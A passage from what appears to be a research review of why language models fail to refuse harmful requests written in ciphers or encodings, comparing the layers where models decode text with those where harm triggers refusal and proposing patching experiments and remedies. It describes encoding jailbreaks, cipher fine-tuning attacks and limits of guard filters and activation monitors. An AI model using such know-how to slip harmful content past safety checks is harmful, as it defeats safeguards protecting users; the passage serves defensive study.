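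The late peaks may reflect the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse. In the layers just before the output, a feature that represents the opening words of a refusal would predict the reply very well. Changing the features did affect how often the models gave harmful replies, but sometimes also changed the language of the reply, so the features were not purely about safety.

Models may still use much of the same refusal mechanism across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction is much the same across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts are most clearly separated in English. A model could then use the same layers to refuse in Hindi and English, but refuse less often in Hindi because those layers receive a weaker harm signal.

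### Which results can give a safety depth

To measure the safety depth, a researcher would add a harm direction at the end of a harmless instruction, one layer at a time. The safety depth is the last layer at which this raises the refusal rate by more than adding a random vector of equal length does. The table shows how closely existing results approximate this measurement. Relative depth is the published layer number divided by the number of layers. Most of the studies number their layers from zero, so the relative depths may be too low by up to one layer.

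| Study | Model | Method | Layers | Relative depth | Use as a safety depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Classifiers on hidden states | Over 95% by layer 3 | 0.09 | No: separability only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Logit lens | 16–24 | 0.50–0.75 | No: signs of refusal, not its cause |
| Li, Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sparse-autoencoder features | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 0.09–0.47 | No: content only |
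| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, English | Features that predict the reply | 19 and 23 | 0.59 and 0.72 | No: correlation with the reply |
| Zong and colleagues | Qwen and Llama pairs | Copying feedforward weights | 8–11 | 0.25–0.39 | No: where training left its effects |
| Li, Su and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Upper edge of the "safety layers" | 13, 16, 28 | 0.41–0.88 | No: unstable across datasets |
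| Li, Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Scaling one layer | 8 in many languages | 0.25 | Rough guide: changes refusal, but also other processing |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Adding a refusal direction | 12 | 0.38 | Lower limit for a refusal signal |
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Adding a harmfulness direction | A token position, not a layer | – | The right intervention; needs the last effective layer |

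None of the rows gives a final safety depth. Repeating the intervention of Zhao, Huang and colleagues at every layer would measure it directly. The layer that Arditi and colleagues chose gives only a minimum for how late a refusal signal still works, and the last layer at which a harm signal still works could be earlier or later than 12.

In Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, layers 8 to 11 seem to help turn recognised harm into refusal, and signs of the refusal are already readable by layers 16 to 24. This suggests a provisional safety depth somewhere between layers 8 and 24, or 0.25 to 0.75 of the way up. Even the upper end is uncertain, since Li and Harris found many more harmful replies when a Llama-3-8B system could skip layers from 17 upwards.

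## Comparing the two depths and testing whether the order matters

According to the late-formation hypothesis, a model decodes a payload only after the last layer at which a harm signal can still cause a refusal. No published study seems to have measured both depths in one model on the same encoded text.

One difficulty is finding a suitable model. Much of the work on safety layers used Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are poor at decoding. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left Llama-3.1-8B out of its base64 test for this reason but included the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. A model of that size might be a better choice for base64, but not for ROT-13, which none of the tested models could decode.

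### A procedure for one model

1. Choose one model, and an encoding that it can decode without writing out the plaintext.
2. Write matched harmful and harmless prompts on several topics. Give the model each prompt in plaintext and in encoded form, with the same wrapper.
3. At every layer, fit one probe for topic and another for harm on half of the plaintexts. Score both on encoded versions of the other half, at the last payload token.
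4. Record the first layer at which the topic probe passes its threshold. This is the decoding depth.
5. Measure the safety depth at the same token by adding a harm direction to harmless encoded prompts, with a random direction as the control.
6. Fix both thresholds before looking at the encoded results. Then repeat the analysis on resampled prompts to see how far each depth moves.

The fifth step works only if the model normally answers harmless prompts in that encoding. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all harmless prompts written in lookalike letters, which left almost no room for refusals to increase. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tested mathematical bold letters, a surface disguise that three of its four models could read. Llama refused 41 of 100 harmless prompts in bold and Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 9, so Qwen would leave much more room for an increase.

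The harm direction may also contain some of the refusal direction. *HARC* found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two were most alike around layer 12 and least alike at layers 20 to 28. Adding the harm direction at layer 12 could therefore cause refusals partly because it also adds some of the refusal direction. To avoid this, researchers can subtract the part of the harm direction that lies along the refusal direction.

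### Why the last effective layer matters

In Llama 3 8B, classifiers could separate harmful from harmless plaintext prompts by layer 3. If researchers used that layer as the safety depth, they would conclude that a payload decoded at layer 6 came too late, even though the layers that seem to turn information about harm into a refusal had yet to run. For encoded text, researchers need to know the latest layer at which that information can arrive and still change the reply.

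Plaintext prompts also provide a check on the procedure. If a model refuses a harmful plaintext prompt because of its content, it must have recovered enough of that content by the safety depth, so the plaintext depth should be no greater than the safety depth. If a logit lens first shows the words of a plain English request at layer 22, but the safety depth is 18, then the lens is detecting the content after the model can already use it. The same lens would also make the recovery of encoded text look late.

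### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests a 32-layer model on encoded sentences about cooking and travel. On encodings that the model can't decode, the topic probe has a control floor of 0.66. On plaintext its AUROC is 0.92. The researcher sets the threshold halfway between them:

(0.66 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.79

For the safety depth, the researcher requires the harm direction to cause at least 10 more refusals per 100 prompts than a random direction does.

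| Layer | Topic AUROC on encoded text | Extra refusals per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.70 | 41 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 30 |
| 18 | 0.77 | 14 |
| 19 | 0.78 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 22 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 1 |

The encoded text first passes the threshold at layer 20, but supplying a harm signal changes refusals only when it is done at layer 18 or earlier. The decoding depth exceeds the safety depth by two layers, as the late-formation hypothesis predicts.

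A slightly different analysis would reverse this result. With a threshold of 0.725, a quarter of the way from the floor to the plaintext score, the text passes by layer 16, in time for the safety computation. With the original threshold but a requirement of only 5 extra refusals, the safety depth rises to at least 20 and the text is no longer late. A similarity score that detected the content at layer 11 would also reverse the result.

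The choice of vector to probe also matters, because a weaker probe may pass a fixed threshold at a later layer. He, Sel and colleagues found that harm probes worked less well on the residual stream than on the separate outputs of attention or the feedforward networks.

Sampling error could account for the two-layer gap. With 100 sentences on each topic, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.86. The researcher can resample the sentences, recompute both depths each time and report how often the decoding depth is greater. If it were greater in only 640 of 1,000 resamples, the evidence for late formation would be weak. A ten-layer gap that appeared at every reasonable threshold would be much more convincing.

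Comparing the strength of the signal may be better than comparing the layers at which it passes a threshold, because the researcher doesn't have to choose an AUROC threshold. Suppose that adding 4 units of the harm direction at layer 18 makes the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. If harmful plaintext has 6 units at that layer and its encoded form has 1, the encoded signal is too weak at the layer where it would trigger refusal.

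### Comparing published depths

The table gives some of the published measurements as relative depths.

| Measurement | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Names in ROT-13 reasoning, peak of a concept probe (Fang and Marks) | Fine-tuned Llama 70B | 0.25 |
| Words in ROT-13 reasoning, peak of the logit lens (Fang and Marks) | Fine-tuned Llama 70B | 0.72 |
| Sensitive prompts in a letter cipher, rise above ordinary prompts (*How Alignment Routes*) | Phi-4-mini | 0.75–0.91 |
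| Features predicting harmful replies in English (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 |
| The same | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 |
| The same | Gemma 2 9B | 0.95 |
| Harm and refusal directions most alike (*HARC*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 |

These figures do not test whether decoding comes too late for safety features, because the ROT-13 model was writing a cipher rather than reading one, and the safety results come from a smaller model on ordinary text. The result also depends on how decoding depth is measured. Subtracting the harm-feature depth in Llama 3.1 8B from the logit-lens peak gives 0.72 − 0.59 = 0.13, which suggests that decoding comes too late. Using the concept probe instead gives 0.25 − 0.59 = −0.34, which suggests that it comes early enough.

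Relative depth may be misleading when models differ in size. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studied models trained to answer questions that need several facts in sequence. The models looked up the facts layer by layer, and the paper derives a lower bound showing that this method needs more layers as the number of steps grows. If decoding a cipher also takes a fixed number of steps, the same computation could take 12 layers in both a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one, which would give relative depths of 0.38 and 0.15.

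Measuring both depths in one model removes these problems, but the model still may not compute information in the order in which it becomes readable. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested questions with up to four steps by inserting vectors from the question into a second prompt that made the model describe what they contained. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the question's last token at layer 4.2 on average. The first intermediate fact, read at the subject of the question, became readable later, at layer 5.6.

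One proposal is that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select the answer. In encoded text, a few recognisable fragments could similarly lead the model to recall a related word before it has decoded the sentence. To test whether the order matters, researchers have to change what a layer receives and see whether the reply changes.

### Copying states from the plaintext run

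One test runs the same prompt twice, in plaintext and in encoded form. The researcher records a vector from the plaintext run and copies it into the encoded run at the same layer and matching position. Repeating this layer by layer shows where information from the plaintext can still restore a refusal. The two forms usually contain different numbers of tokens, so the natural positions for copying are the ones both runs share, which are the last payload token and the template tokens after it.

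*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a score for copying between harmful and harmless prompts that researchers could adapt to this test:

effect(ℓ) = [R(copied at ℓ) − R(encoded)] / [R(plain) − R(encoded)]

R is the model's score for the most likely refusal token minus its score for the most likely compliance token. If R is 6 in plaintext, −2 in the encoded run and 4 after copying, then copying recovers 6 of the 8 points lost to encoding, an effect of 0.75. An effect of 0 means copying did not change R, and 1 means it fully restored the plaintext preference for refusing.

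Copying a whole vector can give a false result, because a vector from a late layer may already contain the decision to refuse. It would be more informative to copy only the harm component:

h′ = h_enc + [v · (h_plain − h_enc)] v

where v is the harm direction with its length set to 1. The new vector h′ has the same amount of harm signal as the plaintext, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the encoded run.

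The test also needs a vector copied from a harmless prompt, because replacing a vector can disrupt the reply enough to cause a refusal by itself. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a different kind of jailbreak. Inserting the average vector for harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did inserting the average for harmless prompts, at every layer. Adding only the harm direction had a smaller but more specific effect, restoring refusal on 42% of unseen harmful prompts, compared with 13% for random directions of the same length.

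If copying restores refusal only up to layer 18, that is good evidence that the safety depth is about 18 on the encoded prompts themselves. It doesn't show why the harm signal was missing, because supplying the signal should restore refusal whether the model never decoded the payload, decoded it too late, or decoded it without representing it as harmful.

### Feeding a late state back

A second test uses only the encoded run and copies a later layer's vector into an earlier layer, as Biran and colleagues did with two-step questions. If the later vector contains the decoded meaning, the earlier layers can now process it. A model that failed to refuse only because the meaning formed too late should then refuse.

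They counted a prompt as repaired if any pair of layers worked, which makes chance successes likely. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing a refusal by accident, at least one would do so for 63% of prompts. Researchers should therefore choose the pair on one set of prompts and test it on another that includes harmless prompts in the same encoding.

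The late-formation hypothesis also predicts which pairs of source and target layers should work. In the invented example, the source has to be at layer 20 or above, where the model has decoded the text, and the target at layer 18 or below, where a harm signal still matters. That leaves 234 of the 496 pairs. If copying from layer 12 to layer 7 worked just as well, the benefit may come from running some layers twice.

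Results on two-step questions suggest this is a real possibility. When Biran and colleagues copied vectors at the end of the first step, the lower source layers worked best. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source and target five layers apart, and accuracy was highest with sources around layers 10 to 12. Liu and colleagues attribute failures on such questions to weak recall or selection of facts. A second pass might improve either one even if nothing had arrived too late.

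Late information can still have some effect. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied questions such as "Who was the spouse of Mozart's mother?" Llama 2 7B gave the right person in 52.3% of 568 cases and the intermediate person, here the mother, in 42.4%. In these failures, information about the intermediate person reached the final position around layer 28 (layers are numbered 0 to 31). The last few layers used it to raise the right answer's score, but they raised the wrong answer's score more. A harm signal that arrives late could similarly make refusal somewhat more likely without making it the most likely reply. Researchers should therefore report the effect at each layer as well as the safety depth.

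A failed test would be only weak evidence against late formation. Vectors from layer 25 can differ greatly in scale and form from those that layer 10 normally receives, so layer 10 may be unable to use the meaning they contain. No published study seems to have used either copying test to explain why a model failed to refuse encoded text.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Readings by the safety depth | Supplying a harm signal in time | Feeding a late state back | Remedy it favours |
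|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never decodes the payload | No plain meaning there or at any later layer | Restores refusal | No effect | Better decoding, or decoding before classification |
| It decodes the payload too late | No plain meaning until a later layer | Restores refusal | Restores refusal | Decoding before classification, or a safety check in higher layers |
| No harm representation forms | Plain meaning, but little harm signal | Restores refusal | Little effect | Safety training on encoded text |
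| Harm does not lead to refusal | Plain meaning and a harm signal | Little effect | Little effect | Safety training on encoded text, aimed at the refusal itself |

Feeding a late state back into an earlier layer is the best way to distinguish late decoding from the other explanations, but real results may not fit the table neatly. Even if the model decoded the payload in time, the test gives the layers that detect harm a second chance to process it, which might be enough to cause a refusal. Prompts in the same encoding can also fail for different reasons, so researchers should report results for each prompt as well as the average.

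### Monitors for models trained on ciphers

Internal monitors offer some indirect evidence. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B on several ciphers. They then trained a linear probe on the last token's activations at layer 32 of 80, a relative depth of 0.40, to detect harmful content. The probe flagged at least 96.8% of harmful prompts in each cipher, including ciphers missing from its training data. Probes at most middle layers worked about as well, and performance fell only near the first and last layers.

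The probe detected harm less than halfway through the network, which appears to count against late formation, but Youstra and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in the same ciphers. Their harmless examples came from models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks, so the probe could have separated the two groups by recognising ciphertext or the effects of cipher training. The same problem affects their finding that about 100 separate directions could each identify harm almost perfectly, since many of those directions might reflect format rather than harm.

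A probe trained only on plaintext did poorly on the ciphers, and adding even one family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly. This may be because the models represent harm differently in ciphertext, or because the probe learned from the extra examples what ciphertext looks like. By contrast, the plaintext probes of He, Sel and colleagues, which read all the layers at once, worked on ciphers that a model had learned.

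This contrast could arise if models recover the meaning of encoded text late, because a probe at layer 32 would miss harmful meaning that becomes readable only in later layers, whereas probing every layer would catch it. The two studies also used different models, prompts and probe designs, so the contrast is only suggestive. A more direct experiment would apply a probe trained on plaintext to each layer of a cipher-trained model, with harmless prompts in the same cipher as controls.

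Even that would measure only when harm becomes readable. Some of the fine-tuning by Youstra and colleagues also trained the models to answer harmful prompts in cipher, so these models can't show where an ordinary model's refusal computation ends.

### Choosing a remedy

Decoding prompts before classifying them is the most broadly useful remedy because it gives the safety system ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues cite DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that decodes prompts for a guard classifier and repairs many of its failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends input and output filters that handle common encodings such as base64 and ROT-13, along with monitors that read the model's activations.

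Decoding the text first could help a guard that had failed to decode it, or one that had decoded it without detecting the harm, so the success of this remedy doesn't show which failure occurred. The remedy also requires a decoder that can handle the encoding, which is easy for base64 but much harder for a mapping that someone has just invented. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate every adversarial prompt from every harmless one. A monitor inside the main model avoids part of this problem because it can use whatever the model has decoded.

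Better decoding alone would help a guard model more than a chat model, because a chat model that decodes more text may also answer more harmful requests in that text unless its safety behaviour improves too. If the meaning forms too late, developers could instead train the model to decode earlier or to check for harm in its higher layers. They could also change the architecture. Yu and colleagues added a mechanism that lets lower layers read the vectors of higher ones. It improved the accuracy of four language models on five reasoning datasets, but they did not test it on refusal.

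*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* followed one base model through three stages of a published training recipe and measured how much more often it refused harmful prompts than harmless ones. Between the first stage and the last, this gap rose from 55 to 80 percentage points in plaintext and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. Training helped about as much on encoded prompts as on plaintext, but the encoded gap remained about 34 points smaller. The recipe was general training rather than safety training on encoded prompts, so targeted training might do better. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a model to refuse harmful encoded prompts, then checking whether it refuses more of them while still answering harmless prompts in the same encoding.
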